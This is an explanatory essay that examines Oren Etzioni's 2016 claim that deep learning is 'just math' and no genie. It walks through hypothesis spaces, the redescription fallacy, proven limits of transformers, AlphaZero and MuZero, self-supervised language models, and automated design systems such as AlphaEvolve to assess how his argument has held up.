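# Oren Etzioni's 2016 Argument That Deep Learning Is "Just Math" and Not a Genie

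## What Etzioni argued in 2016

Deep learning is the technique behind most AI systems of the past decade, from face recognition to chatbots. In June 2016 the American computer scientist Oren Etzioni wrote an opinion piece about it for *Wired*, titled "Deep Learning Isn't a Dangerous Magic Genie. It's Just Math". He argued that deep learning is simple mathematics run on an enormous scale and that people build almost every part of a system that learns, so such a system is not a genie about to escape and run amok. He based this argument on an explanation of how machine learning works.

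Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, a non-profit founded by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, and a long-time professor at the University of Washington. He told GeekWire in the spring of 2016 that the institute had opened in January 2014 and had about 50 staff. In the same interview he said that OpenAI concentrated on neural networks, while his institute was more concerned with common sense and understanding ordinary language. He had worked in AI for thirty years, but deep learning, the technique he was playing down, was not his institute's main focus.

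Etzioni was responding to excitement about AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016, it won a five-game match in Seoul by four games to one against Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), called Lee the best player of the last decade. There were also public warnings about AI, the best known of which appeared in Fortune's *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014). Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016) reported that Bill Gates sided with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in an online question session the week of the Go match. Etzioni had been arguing against such fears since a 2014 essay.

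In his opening lines, which UW CSE's *Oren Etzioni in Wired* reproduced on 15 June, Etzioni conceded that deep learning could identify faces, recognise speech, translate, and beat the top human players at Go. He quoted Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, then argued that deep learning is not magic.

### Neural networks and how people train them

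A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes the total on, usually after a small fixed adjustment such as turning negative totals into zero. In deep learning, the units are arranged in many layers, each feeding the next. When the network gives a wrong output, a training procedure works out which way to adjust each weight to make the output slightly less wrong, then adjusts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same account in outline and describes the resemblance to brains as loose. The "just math" in Etzioni's title refers to this multiplication, addition and small corrections, repeated a very large number of times. Whether that description limits what a network can do is a separate question.

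Training needs some signal of what counts as wrong, and kinds of machine learning are usually named according to the source of that signal. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer, usually supplied by a person, such as the label "cat" or "dog" for a picture. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers. A program might sort uncaptioned animal photographs into groups of similar ones, but the groups would have no labels. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to get more of it. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper on surprising behaviour in AI systems, contrasts this trial and error with the passive mapping of inputs to outputs in supervised learning. Etzioni's description of a learning system fits supervised learning most directly.

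### Six components, with Go as the example

Etzioni broke any machine-learning system, deep or otherwise, into six components: a performance element, a target function, training data, a data representation, a learning algorithm and a hypothesis space. Most of the list is textbook material. The slides that accompany Tom Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) list the designer's choices as the training experience, what exactly the program should learn, how to represent it, and which algorithm to use. Course slides from UT Austin show the same scheme with a performance element at the end. Mitchell, who had supervised Etzioni's doctorate, used checkers as his running example. Etzioni used Go, and the AlphaGo paper, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), makes it possible to put numbers on each component.

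The *target function* is the mapping the system is meant to learn. For Go, it takes a board position and returns a good move. Nobody can write this function down, so the system learns it from examples.

The *training data* are the examples, which in Etzioni's account are Go positions, each labelled with the move a human expert chose. Silver and colleagues used 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on an internet Go server by people of high amateur rank or above, and set aside a million of the positions for testing. Nobody had to annotate the positions because the players' moves served as the labels.

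The *data representation* is the form in which the program receives a position, typically a list of variables fixed in advance. AlphaGo's designers described each position with 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, or 17,328 numbers in all. Some grids record where the stones are. Others record facts useful to a Go player, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones, or whether a move would succeed in a standard capturing sequence called a ladder. On positions it had not seen, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time with all 48 grids and 55.7 percent with only the raw board and recent moves. The difference is small, but the team found that small gains in accuracy led to large gains in playing strength.

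The *learning algorithm* does the adjusting. For the expert positions the rule was

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂σ

where s is a position, a is the move the expert made, p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that move, and σ stands for the weights. In words: shift every weight in whichever direction would have made the expert's move more probable. DeepMind's machines did this 340 million times, sixteen positions at a time, over about three weeks.

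The *hypothesis space*, which is central to the argument, is the set of all functions that the system could end up computing. AlphaGo's move-choosing network had 13 layers, and the dimensions its designers published imply roughly 3.9 million weights. Each possible setting of those weights gives one function, and together these functions make up the hypothesis space. The space is vast, but every function in it takes in 48 grids of Go features and gives out probabilities for points on a Go board.

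The remaining part is the *performance element*, which acts. In Go, it makes the moves. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations rather than simply playing the network's top choice. It used the network to choose which continuations to explore, and evaluated the resulting positions partly with another network and partly by playing them out quickly to the end. It then played the move that the search had visited most often.

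AlphaGo's training went beyond expert examples. After the supervised stage its designers had the network play against earlier versions of itself, with a rule of almost the same form:

Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here a is the program's own move, ρ stands for the weights of the new network, and z is +1 if the program won the game and −1 if it lost. Training makes moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The resulting network beat its supervised predecessor in more than 80 percent of games, and its self-play then supplied 30 million further positions for training the network that judges who is ahead. People still wrote the reward and the rules, but no expert marked which moves in those games were good.

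### What the program cannot do

Etzioni concluded from the six components that a learning program cannot modify its components, modify itself, or learn a function outside its hypothesis space.

The limit on components means that AlphaGo could not exchange Go for another target function, redesign its 48 grids, or decide that it needed a different sort of data. Training changes the weights, which determine how the program plays, so Etzioni's claim about self-modification makes sense only if "itself" means the code, the arrangement of layers and the training procedure. The limit on the hypothesis space is easiest to see in a much smaller system. A program that can only draw straight lines through data will find the best straight line but never a curve, no matter how much data it has.

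To support his case for these limits, Etzioni wrote that AlphaGo could not learn to play chess without extensive human labour. Judging by the AlphaGo paper, this labour would have included replacing the representation, the set of legal moves, the expert games and the simulator, and then training everything again. He told GeekWire that "behind any AI program that works" is a huge amount of human ingenuity and "blood, sweat and tears". In an October 2017 lecture, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (Etzioni, 2017), he said that people define the categories and label the data by hand, and that the algorithm does only "the last mile of learning". According to MIT Technology Review, he put the human share of machine learning at 99 percent at a conference in San Francisco.

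He also wrote that learning from unlabelled data is much harder than learning from labelled data. This matters because labels are the argument's most visible example of human labour. If programs could learn without them, people would contribute much less.

Etzioni's last supporting claim was that nobody knew how to represent the meaning of a sentence for a machine. A Go position is easy to turn into numbers, but a sentence has no such obvious form. This was Etzioni's own research area, and he gave evidence from it in an interview that autumn, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He described a system from his university days that had indexed five billion web pages and extracted their sentences. He and his colleagues could not turn those sentences into something a machine could reason with as people do.

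His institute had also offered a $50,000 prize for software that could take a standard eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for months, and none scored above 60 percent, even though the questions were multiple choice. The best entries relied on word statistics. For example, a program could choose an iron bat over a plastic spoon or a wooden fork as the best conductor of electricity because "iron" and "electricity" appear together in documents more often than "plastic" and "electricity" do. Etzioni called such answers educated guesses, as opposed to careful reasoning.

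### The argument in numbered steps

The list below puts Etzioni's argument in order and labels each premise as a definition, a report on the state of things in 2016, or a forecast. Premises 7 and 11 state in full two links that the conclusions need.

1. Deep learning is the adjustment of a neural network's weights to fit data, by simple mathematics on an enormous scale. *Definition.*
2. Every machine-learning system consists of the six components. *Definition.*
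3. People supply those components. *Report on 2016.*
4. A learning program cannot modify its components. *Report on 2016, in the wording of a general truth.*
5. A learning program cannot modify itself. *Report on 2016, in the wording of a general truth.*
6. A learning program cannot learn a function outside its hypothesis space. *Definition.*
7. Getting better at a task does not give a program the power to act outside that task. *Definition or report, depending on what autonomy means.*
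8. AlphaGo could not learn chess without extensive human labour. *Report on 2016.*
9. Learning without labels is much harder than learning with them. *Report on 2016.*
10. Nobody knows how to represent the meaning of a sentence for a machine. *Report on 2016.*
11. Gaps of this kind will take a long time to close. *Forecast.*

Premises 1 to 7 lead to the conclusion that making an AI program more intelligent does not by itself make it more autonomous. Together with premises 8 to 11, they lead to the conclusion that machine learning is not a genie about to spring from a bottle. Etzioni stated this in the closing lines that UW CSE quoted, where he described machine learning as a step in a "decades-long (or, perhaps, centuries-long)" effort to understand intelligence and build human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the broad range of mental tasks.

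Etzioni explained the link between intelligence and autonomy most clearly in the 2017 lecture, where he called the two "orthogonal". AlphaGo, he said, was free only to choose its next move and could not even decide to play another game. Autonomy in that example means choosing one's own tasks. Elsewhere in the lecture, his example was a weapon that launches itself and kills without a human in the loop, which is autonomy in the more ordinary sense of acting without step-by-step direction. A program could have a great deal of this second kind of autonomy and none of the first, so the conclusion that AI does not beget autonomy contains two claims, and one could be true and the other false.

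The piece is also hard to score against later events because it contains almost no dated predictions. Etzioni did not say how long programs would remain unable to learn chess on their own or make sense of a sentence. "Cannot" may describe the programs of 2016 or all programs of the kind. He set no threshold for "extensive" human labour, and something "much harder" could still have been achieved the following year. The one phrase that gives a length of time, in decades, does not say when they begin. Etzioni liked to say that AlphaGo's overnight success was 50 years in the making. If the effort to build human-level AI likewise began in the 1950s, it was already decades long when he wrote, and the phrase rules out very little. It is a forecast that could prove wrong only if he meant decades from 2016.

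## Does being "just math" limit what a system can do?

The phrase "just math" in Etzioni's title can mean three things. The first is that nothing magical happens inside a neural network, which is true because every output follows by arithmetic from the input and the weights. The second is that the basic operations are simple, which is also true. The third is that a system made of simple operations must have modest abilities. This is the claim that would reassure someone worried about AI, but it does not follow from the other two.

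Knowing that a system is "just math" doesn't tell us what it can do. A chemist could accurately call a brain "just chemistry", since brain cells pump charged atoms across membranes and release molecules that act on other cells. But that description fits a frog's brain as well as a mathematician's, and nobody could use it to work out which of the two can do algebra. Likewise, an untrained copy of AlphaGo's move-choosing network, with random weights, does the same multiplications and additions as the trained one but picks arbitrary moves. The trained network picks good moves only because its weights have different values.

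### The redescription fallacy and "justaism"

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. Someone commits it by concluding that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its operations can be described in less abstract, more deflating terms. Millière and Buckner had in mind arguments about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which developers first train to predict the next word or piece of a word. By the same logic, they write, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They say such an argument is valid only if critics also show that a system of the kind described inherently lacks the capacity.

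Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find two mistakes in the claim that language models only predict words. It leaves out the further training developers give a model after the prediction stage, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* applies the point to people, arguing that at any level of description where a language model merely predicts the next word, a person merely predicts the next sensation.

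In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocks a "religion of Justaism" whose followers hold that GPT, OpenAI's language model, is "justa" next-token predictor, function approximator or gigantic autocomplete. According to Aaronson, they infer that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy, which resembles Etzioni's step from "just math" to "not a genie". Aaronson objects that they merge the question of whether AI will surpass people at every task with the question of whether it will ever "truly think". The first question is empirical, and one could answer yes to it while still denying that AI will ever truly think.

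Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that a deflating explanation displaces a richer one only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the deflating one is better. It is hard to show that they compete, because most people accept that the same human action has both a neurological and a psychological explanation. Nor is "it's just doing matrix multiplication" (multiplying and adding whole layers at once) clearly better, because it fits any output and so predicts none in advance. If a model passes a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs, for example, the description fits whether the model used shallow pattern matching or a general ability to reason about minds.

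They accept that some deflationary explanations do compete with the view that a model has a mind. For example, a model trained on human accounts of conscious experience will plausibly produce such accounts whether or not it has any experience. They are writing about minds rather than danger, but their point about prediction applies to both, because a description that fits every possible output cannot rule out the harmful ones.

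These points weaken Etzioni's title more than his argument. He came close to the fallacy in 2020, when he said that the method of GPT-3, an early large language model, was too simple to amount to understanding. But in 2016 he also named a specific limit, the hypothesis space, as Millière and Buckner ask critics to do.

### When a mechanism is evidence of a limit

Deep learning is function fitting, a much larger version of drawing a curve through measurements in a physics class. This description sets no limit by itself, since one can describe any behaviour, intelligent or not, as a function from what a system senses to what it does. For any given task, the practical questions are whether a network that people can afford to run can represent the function, and whether the available examples are enough to find it. A sceptic can say that success at recognising faces mainly shows that this function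 was easier to fit than people had thought, and that the functions behind other abilities may still be out of reach.

The linguist Emily Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She argues that the term covers unrelated technologies, such as programs for Go, protein structure and translation, which are "all purpose-built" even where they share components. She separates three things that researchers call generalisation: a system working on data it has not seen before, a type of algorithm working on many kinds of data, although each system trained with it remains specialised, and a hoped-for algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. She considers the third far more problematic. She also points out that the founders of the field, in their 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth, only conjectured that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence,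 and then proceeded as if this were true.

If some part of intelligence were not computable, no amount of arithmetic would reproduce it, and being "just math" would limit what a system can do. Bender is right that the founders did not prove that all of intelligence is computable, but their conjecture could still be true. Even if it is false, a system could be very capable, or do a great deal of harm, using only computable abilities.

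In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove a limit of the kind the sceptics need. They argued that learning human-like intelligence from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed becomes impractically long as the problem grows. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the same proof would apply to learning to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, which neural networks had done years before. He traced the error to an assumption that the data could follow almost any pattern. No method can learn every possible function efficiently, but human behaviour is highly structured, and nobody has shown that functions with that structure are unlearnable. Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown that they are learnable either.

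### A learner confined to straight lines

The hypothesis space is the exact version of Etzioni's claim. Suppose a program sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and has to predict the next one. Let x be the position in the sequence, so x is 1, 2 and 3 for these numbers. The table shows the best answer from each of three hypothesis spaces, meaning the one with the smallest total of squared errors.

| The program may use | Best fit | Fourth number | Tenth number |
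|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 3x − 4/3 | about 10.7 | about 28.7 |
| Quadratics | x² − x + 2 | 14 | 92 |
| Repeated doubling | 2ˣ | 16 | 1,024 |

More data will not help the straight-line program find the doubling rule. If it learns that the fourth number is 16, its best line becomes 4.6x − 4, which gives 19 for the fifth number, while doubling gives 32. Etzioni's limit holds by definition, but how much it rules out depends entirely on the size of the space, and for straight lines it rules out nearly everything.

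The other two rows show a different problem. The quadratic and the doubling rule both fit 2, 4, 8 perfectly but give different values for every later term. A program whose space contained both could not choose between them from the data alone and would need some built-in preference, which researchers call an inductive bias.

### What universal approximation promises

Neural networks have very large hypothesis spaces. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if it has enough units. Mathematicians proved several versions of this result, called the universal approximation theorem, around 1989.

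It is easy to see why with units that turn negative totals into zero. Each such unit contributes a line that is flat up to some point and then slopes, so a sum of them is a line with bends in it. Three units are enough to pass through the first four numbers of the doubling sequence:

y = 2 + 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2) + 4·max(0, x − 3)

This gives 2, 4, 8 and 16 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Between those points it differs from the true doubling curve by at most about 0.69. Adding bends at the half steps reduces the largest gap to about 0.20, and more units would make it as small as desired.

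At x = 5, however, the three-unit network gives 24, while doubling gives 32. The theorem covers only the range fixed in advance, and it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish that training will find them or how many examples are needed, and a network that matches its examples closely may still be wrong about new ones. So the theorem rules out the crude form of Etzioni's limit, in which simple units can compute only simple functions, but it doesn't show that a network will learn any particular thing.

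Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a very large hypothesis space does not make learning worse if the program also has a mild preference for simple functions. Statisticians used to expect that it would, because a flexible program can fit the noise in its data. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that gets heavier for each higher power. When the data lie on a straight line, the program fits a straight line, because using higher powers would increase the penalty without improving the fit. When the data are more complicated, it uses more of the powers. In Wilson's tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, this program always did at least as well as both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power polynomial.

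He backs this with a bound that is decades old. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + Δ·√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n]

Here h is the function the program settled on, P(h) is the weight that function has under a preference fixed before seeing the data, n is the number of examples, and Δ is the range of possible errors. The formula does not include the number of functions in the space, so a program can have an enormous space and still do well on new data, as long as the preference favours the function it finds and the new data come from the same source as the old. The preference matters as much as the size of the space. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) warns that a program may not home in on the truth efficiently even if its space contains it.

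### Proven limits on language models

Computer scientists have since derived limits from the structure of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these limits. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. If it must answer in a single pass and its internal numbers have a realistic number of digits, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve with "and", "or" and "not" gates plus gates that take a majority vote. The proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits. The combined circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

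*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task in which a model is given the links of two separate chains of equal length and a starting point, and must find the last item on the chain that contains that point. Assuming a standard but unproved conjecture about circuits, a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this in one pass for chains of every length. Evidence of this sort makes it valid to argue from a system's mechanism to its limits.

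The limit loosens when the model can write down intermediate steps, because each step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can follow the chain one link at a time. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds essentially nothing to what the model can solve. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, roughly those computer scientists consider feasible. With no bound on the steps, it can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so compute anything computable.

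These results concern what some setting of the weights could do, but training may not reach that setting. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues. Under their model of learning, a transformer can learn a task from examples and then perform it correctly on longer and longer inputs only if the task is in TC⁰, even when the transformer may write intermediate steps. This is a much better argument for a limit on what a system can do than simplicity is. However, the theorem concerns correctness on inputs of unlimited length, so it doesn't establish how well a model does at the lengths people use.

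### Learning a task from the prompt

Language models can also take up a task after training. Millière and Buckner give the example of a prompt (the text a user supplies) with a few English sentences and their French translations, followed by a new English sentence. The model then translates the new sentence into French without any change to its weights. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. It can seem to take the model outside its hypothesis space, because the model appears to acquire a new function without training.

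A model that learns a pattern from examples in its prompt is still computing a fixed function. Training selects one function f, whose input is the whole prompt, including the examples E and the new question x. Holding the examples fixed gives a narrower function, g(x) = f(E, x), and different examples give a different g. Suppose the prompt contains the sequences "2, 4, 8" and "3, 6, 12" and then the beginning "5, 10". A model that picks up the pattern will continue with 20. If the earlier sequences were "2, 4, 6" and "3, 6, 9", it would continue with 15. The same f includes both doubling and adding, and the prompt determines which one is used.

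Etzioni's premise therefore holds, but it rules out far less for a language model than it did for AlphaGo. AlphaGo's input was a Go position, so it could not be given an example of a chess move. A language model takes in text, which can describe almost any task. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a proof that a single transformer of fixed size can match a Turing machine if the prompt contains a suitable program and the model can write enough steps. Such a transformer could compute anything a computer can without leaving its hypothesis space. The proof does not show that a model trained on ordinary text would follow every such program correctly.

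In-context learning also makes Bender's word "purpose-built" harder to apply, because the same weights translate, summarise and write computer code. Etzioni said people would have to assemble a new set of components to get from Go to chess, but nobody had to do that for each of these tasks. Bender could answer that a language model has one purpose, producing text, which fairly describes how people build it.

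Connecting a model to other software widens the range again. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that current models are, mechanically, next-token predictors, but adds that when developers place one in a loop with tools, its predictions become actions and the results return as new input, which changes the system without changing the predictor. A model that cannot follow a long chain of links in one pass may be able to write a short program that does, run it and read off the answer. The proven limit on a single pass still applies to the model, but it no longer limits what the model and the computer can do together.

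## How the claimed limits on learning fared

Four years after the *Wired* article, Etzioni still thought that people did nearly all the work in machine learning. In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview with Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he said that machines learn the way baby penguins fish. The parents catch the fish, chew it and feed it to their young. Similarly, he said, people define the problem and the representation, and the machine only finds the statistical patterns. By then DeepMind had already removed much of the human work from his main example, the move from Go to chess.

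### From Go to chess without human games

In June 2016, Etzioni wrote that AlphaGo could not learn chess without extensive human labour. Eighteen months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one algorithm and no human games.

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights. It takes in a position and gives out p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. To choose a move, the program explores 800 continuations with the network's guidance. The share of them that begin with each move gives a second, usually better, set of probabilities, π. When the game ends, the rules determine the actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to make this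 quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. The right answers for each position therefore come from the program's own search and the outcome of the game.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, with the same design and settings except for the amount of random noise that made the program try unusual moves. Each network then played a 100-game match against a leading program in its game. The opponent in Go was AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned from self-play alone.

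| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, which generated the games. In the matches AlphaZero also ran on different hardware from Stockfish and Elmo, so the scores are not a pure comparison of methods. But Etzioni's claim was about human labour, so the hardware matters less than the fact that nobody supplied expert games or advice on strategy.

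People still supplied the rules, which the search used to work out where each move led and who had won. They also chose how to represent positions and moves. The Go input shrank from AlphaGo's 48 grids to 17, which recorded only the stones in the last eight positions and the player's colour. Chess needed 119 grids, including some for castling and repeated positions, and a scheme for encoding 4,672 possible moves. When Silver and colleagues replaced this scheme with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

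Etzioni was right about AlphaGo, which never learned chess. He was wrong if he meant that each new game would need extensive labour. DeepMind's researchers worked hard on the general algorithm, but after that a new board game needed little more than its rules and a way to encode them. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong, though "general" here means three board games.

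DeepMind's next program, MuZero, did not need the rules for its search. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it learns three functions:

s⁰ = h(what the program has observed)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, s⁰. The function g takes those numbers and an imagined move a, and predicts the immediate reward r and a new set of numbers. The function f uses the numbers to produce move probabilities and a forecast of the result. During training, the program looks five moves ahead along games it has already played and adjusts all three functions so that their predictions fit the rewards, search results and outcomes of those games. The numbers in s only have to be useful for these predictions, so they need not resemble a board.

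MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and outscored the previous best method in 42 of them. People still wrote the simulators it practised in, which enforced the rules and kept score. But the program now learned part of the representation, which Etzioni had counted as human work.

In a 2020 article Etzioni replied that AlphaZero had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gave him some support, reporting that researchers were struggling to apply such systems outside games. But MuZero had already taken the method to video games when he wrote, and the references in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) include a later use in video compression. All these tasks, however, allow a program to practise millions of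 times and have a computer calculate its score. Medicine and law don't allow this, and self-play did little to bring AI into either field, while language models did much more.

### How plain text supplies its own labels

As further evidence, Etzioni said that learning without labels was much harder than learning with them, and that nobody knew how to represent the meaning of a sentence for a machine. Self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself, got around both problems.

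Take the sentence "Iron conducts electricity better than plastic does". A training program shows the network "Iron", and the right answer is "conducts". It then shows "Iron conducts", and the right answer is "electricity". This sentence of seven words gives six examples, and nobody has to label any of them. (Real models use pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) For each example the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and the error is

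−log p(next word | words so far)

If the network gives "electricity" a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3, and if training raises the probability to 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. AlphaGo's designers had used the same rule on expert moves, but text has far more answers that nobody needs to label than Go does.

Next-word prediction doesn't refute Etzioni's claim that learning without labels is harder, because it does have labels. But he concluded from that claim that people would have to do the labelling, and for next-word prediction they don't. People wrote the text, but for other purposes. In the later stages of training, developers still pay people to write sample answers and compare a model's replies.

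The same process produces a representation of words. Consider a very simple network that predicts the next word from the current word alone. Each current word c has a vector u, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that are random at first, and each possible next word w has a vector v. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the scores of all the candidates into probabilities. Whenever w follows c in the text, training changes the vector of c like this:

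Δu(c) ∝ v(w) − Σ p(w′ | c) · v(w′)

The sum runs over every word w′ in the vocabulary. The update moves the vector of c towards the word that actually came next and away from the average of the network's predictions. "Iron" and "copper" are both often followed by words such as "ore", "wire" and "conducts", so training pushes their vectors in similar directions and they end up close together, without anyone labelling them as metals.

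A large language model goes further, because each of its layers recalculates a word's vector using the other words in the text. "Bank" therefore gets one vector after "river" and another after "savings". After many layers, the vectors carry information about the whole passage.

People still mostly don't know how to write down the meaning of a sentence for a machine, and researchers can only partly explain what these vectors encode. But engineers turned out not to need that knowledge, for a reason suggested by Etzioni's own account of Go. Nobody could write down the function from positions to good moves either, so DeepMind had a network learn it.

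### From science exams to directing research

Etzioni's own institute produced some of the early evidence. The best score in its 2016 contest was 59.3 percent on eighth-grade science questions. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that the institute's Aristo system scored 91.6 percent on eighth-grade questions and more than 83 percent on questions for the final year of high school.

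Aristo combined eight methods of choosing an answer. One used word associations, as the best contest entries had done in 2016. The methods that contributed most to the score used BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Facebook had trained to fill in words missing from ordinary text. The team trained them further on reading-comprehension and science questions. To answer a question, Aristo looked up relevant sentences and gave them to the model with the question and each possible answer in turn. It chose the answer with the highest score.

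Clark and colleagues checked whether Aristo was exploiting quirks of the tests. A version that saw only the answer options got about 38 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so most of the score depended on the question. When the team added four more wrong answers to each question, chosen to fool the system, scores fell by only about 10 percent. Aristo also averaged 93.3 percent on three recent eighth-grade exams that were not in the project's data.

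The result covered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Aristo also made odd mistakes. When asked for the best unit for distances between solar systems, it chose astronomical units, even though it had found a sentence about people often measuring distances to the stars in light years. It apparently did so because another sentence gave astronomical units as the unit for distances within the solar system. The team did not claim that Aristo answered questions as a person would. Even so, by 2019 models trained on unlabelled text had largely solved a task at which every team in the 2016 contest had failed.

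Etzioni remained sceptical about what such models understood. In the 2020 interview he said that GPT-3 could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does, and that nobody should rely on it to take the SAT, the American university entrance test. He told Stanford HAI that if he had to give a program a serious Turing test, which checks whether it can pass for a person in conversation, he would start with the full SAT, including essays. He left open whether language models might be another route to intelligence, since a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird.

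In March 2023, about two and a half years later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 on the SAT's reading and writing section and 700 out of 800 in mathematics. The SAT scores did not include an essay, but GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, a test for graduate school admission. Etzioni's example of something a language model could not do reliably was soon out of date, although these results do not show that he misjudged GPT-3.

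By late 2026, models were doing much harder work through language. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models direct research on eight machine-learning problems. A model had to describe each experiment in words to a separate coding program, which wrote and ran it. The model then read the program's written report and decided what to try next. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached results comparable to human experts' using less than half as much computing time.

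Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their written descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The baseline prediction was that each experiment would score the same as the one before. Models closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the lowest error that random variation would allow. A program unable to use the content of sentences couldn't do this, though one can still ask whether it is understanding in the sense Etzioni meant.

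### Programs that help design learning systems

Etzioni also said that a learning program could not modify its components or itself. In one sense, he is still right about most systems in use, because a trained network normally keeps the same weights while answering questions and cannot rewrite them on its own. But one program can change the design of another, including the next version of itself, and researchers had begun to automate such design changes within months of his article.

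In November 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google described neural architecture search, a method in which one network generates designs for another, such as the size and arrangement of its layers. A computer trained each new network, measured its accuracy on images not used in training, then used that accuracy as the reward for the first network. After 12,800 trials, the method had found a design that classified a standard set of small photographs about as accurately as the best human designs. A learning program had chosen another program's hypothesis space, which Etzioni had treated as a human job. But Zoph and Le had set the kinds of layers and connections it could choose from, so people still defined the hypothesis space of the search itself.

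AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, worked on computer code more generally. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, has a language model alter some of the better ones, scores the results automatically and repeats the process. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it made one piece of the code used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, run 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini helped speed up Gemini's training.

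A 1 percent saving is worth a lot to Google but is a small change to the whole process. AlphaEvolve made deeper changes to a learning system in its work on multiplying grids of numbers, where it altered the rule for adjusting numbers during the search, their starting values and the measure of error. In Etzioni's terms, these are parts of the learning algorithm.

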